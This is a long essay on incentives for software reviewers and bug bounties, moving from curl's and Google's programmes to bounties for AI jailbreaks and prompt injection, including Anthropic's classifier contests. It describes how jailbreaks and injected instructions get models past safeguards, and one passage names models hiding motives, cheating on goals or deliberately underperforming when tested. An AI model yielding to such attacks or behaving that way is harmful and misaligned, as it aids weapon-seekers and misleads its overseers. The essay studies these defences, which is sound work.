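The prospect of review can also make developers more careful before the reviewers see anything. Pat McLellan, a manager in the shuttle software group, told Fishman that without independent verifiers the developers "would tend to be more lax". The Air Force told the National Research Council something similar about its own projects. Both had reason to favor review teams, and neither offered measurements. The best support is that the shuttle's developers started formal inspections partly to leave the verifiers fewer faults to find.

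The opposite can happen if developers decide that checking is now someone else's job. In *Better Testing, Worse Quality?*, Hendrickson (2000) tells a story about a software company that quadruples its test team. The testers find more faults in the next release than in the previous two combined, but customers complain more. The developers have stopped testing their own work, and when one of them asks for more time to get her code right, her team leader tells her to hand it over because they are late. The testers can't keep up with the extra faults.

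In the story, the test manager solves the problem by refusing to add testers to the project. The backlog grows until the developers' leader orders them to test everything thoroughly before handing it over. Hendrickson invented the characters to illustrate the problem, but she had seen several cases of it in more than a dozen years of working in software. An author published by Cisco Press gives similar anecdotes about a developer who left rather than write tests, reportedly because he didn't consider it a programmer's job, and an experienced consultant who kept handing over code full of defects.

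None of this shows which response is more common. In Page's comparison of NASA projects, one project with reviewers had more errors before acceptance testing than one without. Its developers may have been careless, but they may also have been less able or had a harder task.

It is easier to work out how much developer carelessness would cancel the benefit of review. Suppose developers working alone miss 10% of faults, and reviewers would miss 20% of whatever reaches them. The developers would have to miss 50%, five times as many, before the finished program was as bad as it was without reviewers, since 20% of 50% is 10%. But if the reviewers share the developers' blind spots and miss 80% of what reaches them, the developers only have to go from missing 10% to missing 12.5%. Reviewers with too much to check will also miss more, as happened in Hendrickson's story. A weak or overloaded review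 team can therefore make the program worse even if the developers become only slightly less careful.

How carefully developers work probably depends on who suffers when reviewers find a serious fault. On the shuttle project, such a fault meant the developers had lost a round of the competition. In Hendrickson's story, the testers got the blame for delaying the release, so the developers lost nothing by handing over bad code.

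### Comparing the remedies

Each of the usual remedies helps with some of these problems, and most of them make another one worse.

| Remedy | What it improves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole review team | Members can help each other and take on slow work | Some may leave the effort to their colleagues |
| Pay weighted by severity | Serious faults become worth the time | People argue over severity, and planting pays better |
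| A neutral referee | Fewer split reports, exaggerations and unfair rejections | Few people know the system well and have no stake in the outcome |
| Credit for faults prevented | Reviewers share what they know early | Nobody can count faults that never existed |
| Rotation between teams | Builders learn to break things, and reviewing carries less stigma | People may go easy on their former colleagues |
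| No blame for authors | Developers have less reason to hide faults | A developer who plants a fault risks less |

James Whittaker argues for rewarding prevention in Microsoft's *Measuring testers*. He advises managers to judge a tester by how much the developers have improved, rather than by the number or severity of faults found. He would get rid of leaderboards for finding faults, or at least not tie bonuses to them. This would suit the shuttle's developers and verifiers, who argued over credit for faults found before testing began. Under Whittaker's scheme, a verifier whose question led a developer to correct the design would deserve credit, even with no fault to report.

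Evaluating testers is difficult because managers have to use their judgement. Kaner (2002) accepts this in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Software Testers* and recommends looking at several kinds of work, with several samples of each, and asking more than one person. He would use the results for feedback or to decide whether to keep someone, but not to calculate a pay rise. Excluding pay rises is sensible because attaching a sum of money to each judgement would bring back most of the arguments about counting.

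A referee is useful even when no money depends on the decision. The shuttle programme office, which ruled on Intermetrics' recommendations, also paid for the work and wanted the shuttle to fly. An outsider could have settled disputes over severity more credibly, but would have needed to understand the software and might have had to learn about it from the people in dispute.

*Testivus, Testability and Dr Jekill* (Google Testing Blog, 2010) offers some support for having developers and testers share work. The writer, a test engineer, watched three automated builds, which show red when the latest version of a program is broken. The developers' build and the testers' build were almost always red, but when the build that both groups owned broke, people fixed it immediately. The writer had also just moved to sit with a group of developers, and learned more about the code in two weeks than in the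 previous year.

This is one person's observation, and it is hard to reconcile with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which only one person should be responsible for each task. The two may apply to different kinds of problem. Everyone can see a broken build and it stops their work, so there is little chance that both groups will ignore it. A hidden fault inconveniences nobody until it causes a failure, and if developers and reviewers are jointly responsible for finding it, each group can assume that the other has looked.

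Moving reviewers in with developers also makes it harder for the reviewers to keep a shared culture. DeMarco and Lister thought the Black Team's black clothes depended on its members working together, because neighbours who weren't in on the joke would have found them bizarre. An organisation could let developers spend a few months at a time on a review team that has its own office and manager. They would bring recent knowledge of the code and have time to pick up the reviewers' habits, as long as they didn't review their own work.

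## Bug bounties: paying outsiders for faults

Companies use bug bounties to pay outsiders for each fault they find, although Kaner advised employers against paying testers this way. Bounties are attractive because thousands of people may examine the software, and the company pays only those who find something. Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, traces the term to the browser company Netscape, which set aside $50,000 for rewards in 1995. Hackers had been publishing faults in its browser on a public mailing list, and Netscape made secrecy a condition of the rewards. Google started a programme in 2010 and Facebook in 2011. Smaller companies mostly joined later, through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd that run bounties for many clients.

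### How a bounty works

One of the best-documented bounties was for curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. The bounty ran from April 2019 to January 2026. Curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to its lead developer (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

A bounty begins with rules about its scope, meaning what hunters may attack and what the company will pay for. The curl bounty covered the software but not the project's website. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg writes that a surprising number of people still reported that the website exposed information, all of which was already public.

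The rules also give hunters legal permission. Breaking into someone's computer is a crime in most countries, so companies usually promise not to sue hunters who follow the rules. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top hunters. Nearly a quarter of them had kept a fault to themselves because the company had made no such promise. At the time, 93% of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies had no policy for receiving reports.

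A hunter who finds a fault writes a report explaining how to trigger it and what an attacker could do with it. The company then triages the reports, separating valid ones from invalid ones and duplicates, and ranking the valid ones by severity. The curl team typically replied within an hour and took about 36 hours to decide whether a report described a security problem. Most reports to Google don't reveal a fault in a product.

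Only the first person to report a fault gets paid, so someone else may spend weeks finding the same fault and earn nothing. Slow repairs make such duplicates more likely because the fault stays in the software for others to find.

Arguments about severity are common because the reward depends on it. The curl bounty paid about $500 for a low-severity fault, $2,500 for medium and almost $5,000 for high. Stenberg says that hunters normally rated their finds several degrees more severe than his team did, and the team sometimes had to overrule them. Google's published table gives only the maximum rewards. The company's reviewers add money for a good report and deduct some if the attack would work only in limited circumstances.

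The company then fixes the fault and decides whether to publish it. Hunters usually want publication because it proves their skill to employers, while companies worry about embarrassment. Only around a fifth of the vulnerabilities that HackerOne handles become public.

### What a valid fault costs

Suppose a company pays a reward *b* for each valid fault and spends *c* on checking each report. If a share *v* of the reports are valid, the company checks 1/*v* reports for every valid one, so each valid fault costs

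*b* + *c*/*v*

If a bug bounty program pays $1,000 for each valid report, spends $100 checking each report it receives, and finds that 5% are valid, each valid report costs it $1,000 + $100/0.05 = $3,000, two-thirds of which goes to checking. The cost would be about $1,670 if 15% of reports were valid and $11,000 if 1% were.

Duplicates lower *v*, since the company pays to check them and learns nothing new. The formula leaves out repairs and platform fees, and it uses the same checking cost for every report. Stenberg found that long, plausible reports that turned out to be wrong took more time to check than the worst reports, which took only a few minutes to dismiss.

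By late 2024, curl had received 477 reports. About 15% described vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs and 65% described neither. The average reward was $1,220. In 2025, Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. At the low end, that is 1.5 hours of work per report. Each vulnerability found would then take 10 hours of work if 15% of reports describe one, or 30 hours if 5% do. Some of these people had only about three hours a week for curl.

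A company can raise *v* by inviting selected hunters instead of opening the bounty to everyone. According to Sridhar and Ng, public programmes engage 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but receive roughly ten times as many invalid reports. When HackerOne last published figures, 79% of its programmes were private.

Leaving out the cost of checking reports can make a bounty look very cheap. Sridhar and Ng cite an analysis of public programmes that put the average cost at $85,000 a year, less than that of two software engineers in Britain. The average programme found 156 separate vulnerabilities. But the analysis left out platform subscriptions, management and the time people spent sifting reports, so it measured *b* but not *c*/*v*.

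### Whether larger rewards find more faults

Economists use price elasticity to measure how much a reward affects the number of faults reported. It is the percentage change in the number of faults reported divided by the percentage change in the reward. With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward brings in 20% more reported faults.

Raising rewards can make extra faults expensive. If a company receives ten valid reports a month at $1,000 each, it pays $10,000. If it doubles the reward and receives 12, it pays $24,000. The two extra faults cost $7,000 each, because the company also pays double for the ten it would have received anyway.

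Sridhar and Ng estimated that the elasticity of reports with respect to rewards was between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median, using more than 3,800 monthly records of HackerOne programmes from 2014 to 2020. Companies don't set rewards at random, and one whose faults are hard to find may pay more and still receive fewer reports. They tried to correct for such problems with instrumental variables, a technique that relies on changes with an outside cause, such as well-publicised data breaches that lead companies to start bounties.

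The researchers conclude that hunters care mostly about things other than money, since people working mainly for money should respond more strongly to a higher reward. They think this is good news for companies that can't pay much. But elasticity could also be low if hunters want the extra money and can't find more faults, either because few are left or because they lack the skill. The researchers also had no data on the severity of faults or the scope of each programme, and one of them worked for HackerOne, which sells bug bounty services.

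Google's records provide a better test, because in July 2024 the company raised rewards that had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for the most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, covers 957 faults that 487 hunters reported between January 2023 and December 2024, excluding duplicates, ordinary bugs and faults from special events.

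Google received about 13 more faults a month after the change, a rise from about 37 to 50. The elasticity was 0.21 overall, close to the top of the HackerOne range, but 7.24 for faults in the most sensitive systems. Google received six of these in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after, while the average payment for them rose from $7,417 to $16,626. On those figures, each extra fault in these systems cost Google about $17,650 in rewards, which seems cheap for a fault that could affect users worldwide.

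There were few top-tier faults, and the elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2 to 32. Google rewrote the categories in its reward table at the same time, so part of the increase could come from reviewers labelling faults differently. However, the number of reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good also rose, from 1.5 to 5.7 a month. The share of faults rated high or critical in severity didn't change significantly.

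The rise in the total is less certain. In October 2024 Google launched a separate programme for its cloud services, which may itself have attracted bug hunters. When the researchers excluded cloud faults, the total no longer rose, but the numbers of top-tier faults and exceptional reports still did.

Wang and colleagues studied hunters who had taken part before the increase separately from those who joined afterwards. The veterans found fewer faults overall but more of the valuable ones, so they seem to have redirected their efforts in response to the money. The number of newcomers hardly changed. As before, most never found a valid fault, but a small group was much more productive than earlier newcomers had been. The researchers suggest that most hunters come across faults while doing something else and will report them for any reasonable reward, whereas a few professionals go where the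 pay is best.

This may explain why the Google and HackerOne results differ. Paying more does little to increase the total number of reports, but it can attract people who are able to find very serious faults. Some of those people can also sell to brokers, who resell faults to people who want to exploit them. Brokers can offer far more than a bounty does, but they want only certain types of fault.

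### Why hunters move on, and what insiders miss

Bounties tend to receive fewer valid reports as they get older, because hunters find the easy faults first. Maillart and colleagues studied public programmes on HackerOne and argued that rewards don't rise fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty, so hunters do better by moving to a programme that has just opened. They also found that doubling the number of hunters more than doubled the number of faults found. This fits the idea that different people notice different things, and it means that losing hunters makes an old programme less effective at finding faults.

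Sridhar and Ng question whether new programmes take hunters from old ones, and found no significant effect in their larger dataset. Maillart's result might partly reflect companies starting bounties because existing ones were doing well. Wachs found that hunters increasingly specialised in particular companies, which also suggests that some would rather use what they know about a system than start again. A company can slow the decline by adding new code to the programme's scope.

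The value of a bounty depends on whether the company's own staff would have found the same faults. Wang and colleagues call this a major open question, even though they had access to Google's records. The best evidence comes from web browsers. Finifter and colleagues found in 2013 that outsiders' reports accounted for roughly a quarter of the vulnerabilities that Chrome and Firefox repaired and announced over about three years. A 2023 study by Atefi and colleagues compared the faults that outsiders, internal teams and real attackers found in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. The three groups found significantly different types of fault. Outsiders therefore added to the internal teams' work, but they could have concentrated more on the types that attackers exploit. The internal teams might still have found some of the faults that outsiders reported later on their own.

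### Credit as a second currency

Hunters also earn public credit, such as a place in a company's hall of fame, and a published report can help someone without a degree get a job. Some finders name the faults they discover. In 2014 a Google engineer, Neel Mehta, reported a severe fault in the encryption software OpenSSL. A Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently, named it Heartbleed, and created a website and a logo of a bleeding heart for it. The name became famous. Mehta gave his $15,000 bounty to charity.

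It is hard to tell how much credit matters compared with money. In a 2019 HackerOne survey, about 40% of hunters said they took part to learn and build a career, 14% for money and 13% for fun. The sample wasn't representative, and a career also brings in money eventually. Another survey, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that rewards were among the most important motives. HackerOne reports that hunters become much more active when a company starts publishing its faults, but Sridhar and Ng found that a company's fame had little effect on how many valid reports it received.

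A few people who found vulnerabilities in curl declined payment. Most of the rewards went to a small number of skilled hunters, as is common. The most successful, Harry Sintonen, had submitted 25 of the 69 rewarded reports by late 2024 and earned $29,620 from them. That is only about $5,400 a year, so he presumably had reasons besides money for looking.

### Bounties for safety-critical systems

The US Department of Defense ran its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in April and May 2016. More than 1,400 people registered, and participants found 138 valid vulnerabilities. The program cost about $150,000 in total, and the defence secretary, Ash Carter, estimated that hiring a firm to do the same work would have cost over $1 million. But the bounty covered only five public websites and no weapons systems.

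Later programmes came closer to testing equipment that could kill someone. In 2019 the Washington Post reported that the US Air Force had let a small group of vetted hackers examine a device that handles data from the F-15 fighter's cameras and sensors. The group had tested the device the year before without physical access to it. Once they had access, they found serious faults, including some that the Air Force had tried to fix after the first test. From 2020 the Air Force and Space Force also ran a satellite-hacking contest. In 2023 the finalists attacked a small satellite in orbit that had been built for the contest, so no satellite that people relied on was put at risk.

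Carmakers have gone further in letting the public take part. Tesla pays people who report faults in its cars and offers to restore the software if an approved researcher breaks it while working in good faith. At a hacking contest in 2019, two researchers won a Tesla by exploiting its web browser, though this did not give them control of the brakes or steering.

Medical device makers more often accept reports without paying for them, and since 2023 US law has required them to have a plan for handling such reports on new connected devices. A hunter whom the manufacturer doesn't pay may profit another way. In August 2016 the security company MedSec took its findings about St. Jude Medical's heart devices to an investment firm, which bet that St. Jude's share price would fall and then published the findings. MedSec was to share in the profits.

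The fix for the pacemakers came a year later and covered about 465,000 devices in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic to get it, and the update carried a small risk of making the pacemaker malfunction. Browser companies can fix a fault and send everyone the new version within days, but an aircraft manufacturer may first have to repeat much of its testing and satisfy a regulator. A fault that becomes public in the meantime therefore stays dangerous for longer. US regulators try to reduce this delay for medical devices and usually don't require a new review for changes that only improve security.

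Hunters also need access to the system they are examining. Anyone can download curl, but few people own a flight computer, and fewer have a simulator to run it in. A manufacturer could provide both to a selected group under a secrecy agreement, as the Air Force did, but would lose much of the benefit of having many different people look for faults. The Pentagon's private programmes on HackerOne restrict entry to people based in the United States.

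The most serious limitation is that bounties usually pay only for security holes. The software in the Patriot battery at Dhahran and the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners failed in ordinary use, without being hacked, and an outsider who had noticed the problem earlier would probably have had no bounty to claim. A programme that paid for such faults would need to give hunters the requirements and explain how people operate the system, and the hunters would then be doing much the same work as the shuttle's outside reviewers.

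### Floods of machine-written reports

Language models let people write a convincing report without finding a vulnerability. In the first half of 2025, about 20% of the reports to curl were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", and only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Reports that seemed human-written also got worse, possibly because AI had misled their writers.

Stenberg tried several remedies. The news site LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Banning people did not work because they could open a new account the next day. Ridiculing them in public helped a little.

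Others suggested charging a deposit that the project would refund if the report was valid. If a machine writes the report for free, sending it is profitable on average when *p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *d*, where *p* is the chance that the report is valid, *b* is the reward and *d* is the deposit. With no deposit, any chance of a reward makes sending it profitable. With a $1,000 reward and a $50 deposit, the chance has to be at least about 4.8%. Stenberg rejected the idea because handling payments from many countries would be a burden and a fee would deter some people with real faults to report.

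He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 instead. It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities. He suspected that the money was a large part of the problem, but he also published a comparison showing that other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as those for Ruby and Node, hadn't seen a similar rise in reports.

The project returned to HackerOne in March to receive reports, and *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the surprising reports that arrived over the next few months.

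| Period | Bounty | Number of reports | Share that were vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | 477 in total | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double the earlier rate | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The reports probably improved mostly because AI models had improved, rather than because curl had stopped paying for them. Almost every report now involved AI, and developers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, including those of Firefox, which does pay bounties. The number of reports also kept rising without any reward, which is consistent with the low elasticities. Some finders had products to advertise, such as Aisle, a company that makes AI tools for finding faults and found at least 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities.

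Good reports proved harder to cope with than bad ones. By May the curl project was receiving more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Based on Stenberg's estimates of the time and people each report needed, checking thirty a month would take between 45 and 360 hours. The developers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. They felt better almost immediately, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, mentions no known harm to users, though he says it is too early to be sure. The October release was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity. The project had published only two of that severity since 2021.

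On 26 October, curl began handling all but the most serious faults in public so that more people could help. This gives attackers a little more time to exploit those faults. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as its bounty had produced in nearly seven years.

AI tools are much better at finding discrepancies than at judging whether they matter. In November a free scanning service from the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the developers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last was so wrong that its proposed fix would have introduced the fault it warned about. So few counted as vulnerabilities partly because curl had begun to exclude faults that would almost never cause trouble in practice.

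Earlier results were similar. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, reports that tools from Aisle and ZeroPath raised 809 possible issues in 2025, and that about 15% led to fixes. Tsai quotes Stenberg's verdict on five findings from Anthropic's Mythos model: one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

The 36 ordinary bugs take time to handle and don't serve the purpose of a bounty that pays only for security holes. Reports like these might be more welcome in safety-critical software. Stenberg considers many of the bugs theoretical because they involve combinations of options that no user had tried, but the shuttle's worst faults also needed unlikely combinations of events. Curl's developers can wait to repair such a fault until someone runs into it, which the shuttle's developers could not safely do.

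Google's experience in 2026 was less encouraging than curl's. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of faults in its open-source products until at least early 2027. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the "vast majority" of automated reports were invalid. Google had already complained in March about invented and trivial faults, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). Google may have fared worse than curl because it was still paying for reports. Higher rewards probably didn't cause the surge in reports, since Wang and colleagues had used the programme as one of their two comparisons because its rewards hadn't changed. Intel suspended its bounty too, but it hasn't confirmed that AI was the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source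 bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* (2026).

Companies can also run the models themselves, which reduces their need for outsiders. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Microsoft repaired 79 faults in its products in March 2026 and 966 in September, and links the increase to Microsoft's use of Mythos from about April. Finding faults has become easy enough that checking and repairing them is now the harder part for many projects. Google has encouraged hunters to try its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for improvements to open-source software, but repairs also need checking. In a test by the security company 1Password, also described by TechRadar, 49.3% of AI-written repairs left attackers at least one way to exploit the original fault.

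## Bounties for failures of AI models

AI companies run ordinary bug bounties for security holes, such as one that lets a customer read another customer's conversations. A few also pay for reports of harmful behaviour by the model itself. A chatbot may explain how to grow a dangerous virus even when the company's servers are working properly and nobody has broken into them. The fault then lies in what the model learned to do, or in the filters around it.

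Many of these bounties are for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Companies pay most for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a whole class of forbidden requests. Other bounties cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something like a web page, and an AI system that reads the page for a user follows them.

### The idea and the first trials

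Miles Brundage and colleagues argued for "Bias and Safety Bounties" in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could make their claims easier to check. When Patrick Levermore studied the idea for the think tank Rethink Priorities in the first half of 2023, only Twitter and OpenAI had tried it.

In 2022, OpenAI ran a trial contest for reports of problems with ChatGPT's answers. The company received 1,500 entries and gave $500 in credit for its services to each of the best 20, so it paid less than $7 per entry. But one researcher thought OpenAI had learned little from the entries, which added examples of known problems without revealing new kinds. The researcher blamed this mainly on mistakes in setting up the contest.

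Levermore still thought more trials were worthwhile, at $50,000 to $500,000 each. He expected a single report to be worth little, but a company could learn from a large number of them which failures are common. Contests might also reveal talented testers and produce vivid examples of failures that would persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously. He preferred a design in which an independent organisation would define dangerous abilities and pay anyone who got a model to demonstrate one. Prizes would go up to $1 million, though he didn't expect anyone to win the largest. Organisers of other AI prizes had told him that skilled people try harder when they know exactly what they must do to win.

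Levermore expected these bounties to be less successful than those in cybersecurity. A company can often repair a security hole quickly, so the hunter sees a result and the company benefits from the payment. A fix for a model's failure may have to wait for a later version. The harm may also fall on the public instead of the company, which then has less reason to pay for the warning. He wasn't sure that bounties would remain a good idea as models improved, because people who look for dangerous behaviour may produce it. He recommended reviewing that risk every year.

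### The programmes in 2026

Anthropic was already paying invited researchers for finding safety flaws in chatbots' answers by August 2024. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore overstated slightly when it reported that month that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found them. Anthropic's new programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards that it hadn't yet released. The maximum rose to $25,000 in May 2025 and had reached $35,000 by March 2026.

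| Programme | What it covers | Who can take part | Secrecy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Mainly AI agents that attackers hijack or that cause harm | The public | The announcement mentions no agreement | At least $250 |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Agreement covers all findings | Up to $50,000 |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks, on biological threats | Accepted applicants | Agreement covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed | Up to $35,000 |
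| Anthropic's hacking channel | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help hackers | The public | No agreement, but hunters coordinate publication with Anthropic | None |

OpenAI (2026) opened its public safety bounty in March. Hunters can earn a reward by showing that an AI agent, a system that browses websites or takes other actions for a user, does something likely to cause material harm. The company also pays for reports of leaks of its own secrets and of ways around account suspensions. It excludes jailbreaks and says it won't pay for results such as rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine.

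OpenAI runs a separate, private programme for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. In July, OpenAI (2026) made it permanent and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Under the July terms, the programme covered only GPT-5.6 after testing of the previous model ended on 27 July. Participants have to get a model to answer a fixed set of questions. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) each set ten questions on biology and chemistry, while its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five on biology. The questions are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the five-question test is easier.

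Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) works much the same way. Accepted hunters receive the questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its filters in place. The company pays more for forbidden answers that are more detailed and accurate.

In 2026 the US government reportedly suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. After restoring access, Anthropic invited anyone to report jailbreaks that make the model useful for cyberattacks.

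Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of its AI products taking harmful actions or leaking a user's private data, but nothing for jailbreaks, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta paid only for privacy and security problems, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had no bounty for universal jailbreaks. Little had changed at Google, Meta or xAI by August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

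Outsiders know little about what these bounties have found. According to the forum essay, OpenAI's public safety bounty had paid six rewards by about the middle of 2026, with an average of $250 over the previous three months. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say in their terms how many rewards their private programmes have paid.

### Anthropic's public test

Anthropic has published much more about two contests it held to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, then had its model Claude generate many artificial examples from it.

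Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a private bounty on a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. They could earn up to $15,000, but none succeeded. The prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power.

Anthropic then tested an improved version in public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. All of them got past the first question, but nobody got past all eight in the first five days, and four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak, another had found a borderline case, and the other two had found neither. It paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 for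 every hour the 339 participants spent.

The private test's 3,000 hours without a success were limited evidence of safety. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to the shuttle's flights, the true rate could still have been as high as one success per 1,000 hours. The public contest produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, a rate well below that limit. This comparison is rough because the filters, questions and participants were different, and a beginner is less likely than an expert to find a jailbreak in an hour of work.

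Prize money may also have made a difference. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 two days into the public test, and all the successes came afterwards. But by then participants had also spent more time learning how the filters behaved.

Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have watched for suspicious users and blocked new methods. But a real attacker may not need answers to all eight questions, so a test that counts only universal jailbreaks can miss a narrower one that provides the one step the attacker is missing.

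The contest still revealed whether a patient person could find one jailbreak method that works reliably, which is all they need. Anthropic's automated test hadn't revealed this, because it measured how often a typical attempt works. In that test, the improved filters let through 4.4% of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the model without filters.

### Contests for other kinds of failure

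All the jailbreak bounties pay for finding ways to misuse a model, where a person wants it to do something harmful. A model can also misbehave when nobody asks it to, for instance by deceiving its user. In August 2025, OpenAI ran a contest to find such failures in two new models that anyone could download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It offered $500,000 in prizes for new vulnerabilities, including hidden motives, cheating on assigned goals, and deliberately doing badly when the model recognises that it is being tested.

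Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, welcomed the contest but questioned how OpenAI would use the results. The company asked for previously unreported problems without making clear which ones it already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. Weedon, who has led red teams in the games industry, wanted OpenAI to publish which findings led to changes and why. She also thought that emphasizing novel and extreme dangers could distract from harm that AI was already causing.

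Downloadable models suit a contest because bounty hunters can examine them as closely as they like, without needing an account that the company might close. But OpenAI can't fix or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so a finding mostly helps to improve the next model and the defences of people who use the current one.

Outside firms also run contests. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. This contest is closer to Levermore's idea of an independent organiser, although he wanted the organiser to set its own thresholds for dangerous abilities.

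### What hunters and critics object to

Some of the criticism concerns a rule in OpenAI's public safety bounty that an attack must work at least half the time. The forum essay calls this far too strict, because a terrorist group would need only one success. The essay and ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* both present the rule as general, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to prompt injection. The essay also quotes terms under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if the hunter can show they have serious effects and aren't flukes.

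Even for prompt injection, half is a high threshold. If an attack works with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it work at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 50%, someone checking a report has a 97% chance of seeing the attack work within five attempts. If *p* is 10%, they need 29 attempts for a 95% chance. The rule therefore saves the company a lot of checking. But an attacker who put the 10% attack on a web page that 1,000 agents read would still hijack about 100 of them. The timing fault that delayed the shuttle's first launch would have fallen far short of the rule's requirement, because it appeared in only 1 of every 67 starts.

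*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the rewards for security holes that OpenAI introduced in November 2026, with a top payment more than three times the biology bounty's. That maximum is for exceptional finds, and an ordinary critical hole in a core product earns at most $30,000 before bonuses. A universal jailbreak is therefore among the better-paid discoveries, but the $250 average for the public safety bounty is low by comparison.

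According to the essay, the most likely reason for so few rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But few people may know about the bounty, or OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. Because the company doesn't explain which reports it accepts or rejects, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a similar complaint about the private programmes, where the developer grades reports by criteria that hunters can't see. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to give a jailbreak a low grade. The grade can also depend heavily on judgement. In the February 2025 test, Anthropic decided that only one of the four successful jailbreaks was clearly universal, though it published its reasons for the borderline case and paid all four winners, which is more than its rules required.

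Hunters also cannot be sure that a company will act on their reports. Gleave's organisation has contacts at most of the large developers, and he and Barton-Cooper say that the developers listen but dispute severity and set their own timetables for fixes. People without such contacts may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies may ignore some reports because a record of known dangers could help people sue them. This is possible, but understaffed safety teams could also explain the lack of response.

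### Secrecy and the companies' reasons

The companies have good reasons for some of these terms. Publishing a jailbreak before the developer has blocked it could help someone build a weapon. The answers the jailbreak produced remain dangerous even after it is blocked, whereas details of a patched security hole are mostly harmless to people who have installed the patch.

Companies also want to avoid worthless reports. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to be rude, and a public bounty that paid for it would probably receive even more reports than curl's did. The essay suggests that AI models could grade submissions to save time. Anthropic's automatic grader did this in the 2025 test and made few mistakes, though it refused to grade about 1% of submissions and 10% of those for one question.

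The usual argument for excluding jailbreaks from bounties is that they take a long time to fix. Google says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. OpenAI's public bounty pays only for problems with a clear fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. If they are right, developers can use a jailbreak report to fix their filters quickly, even if the underlying model stays the same.

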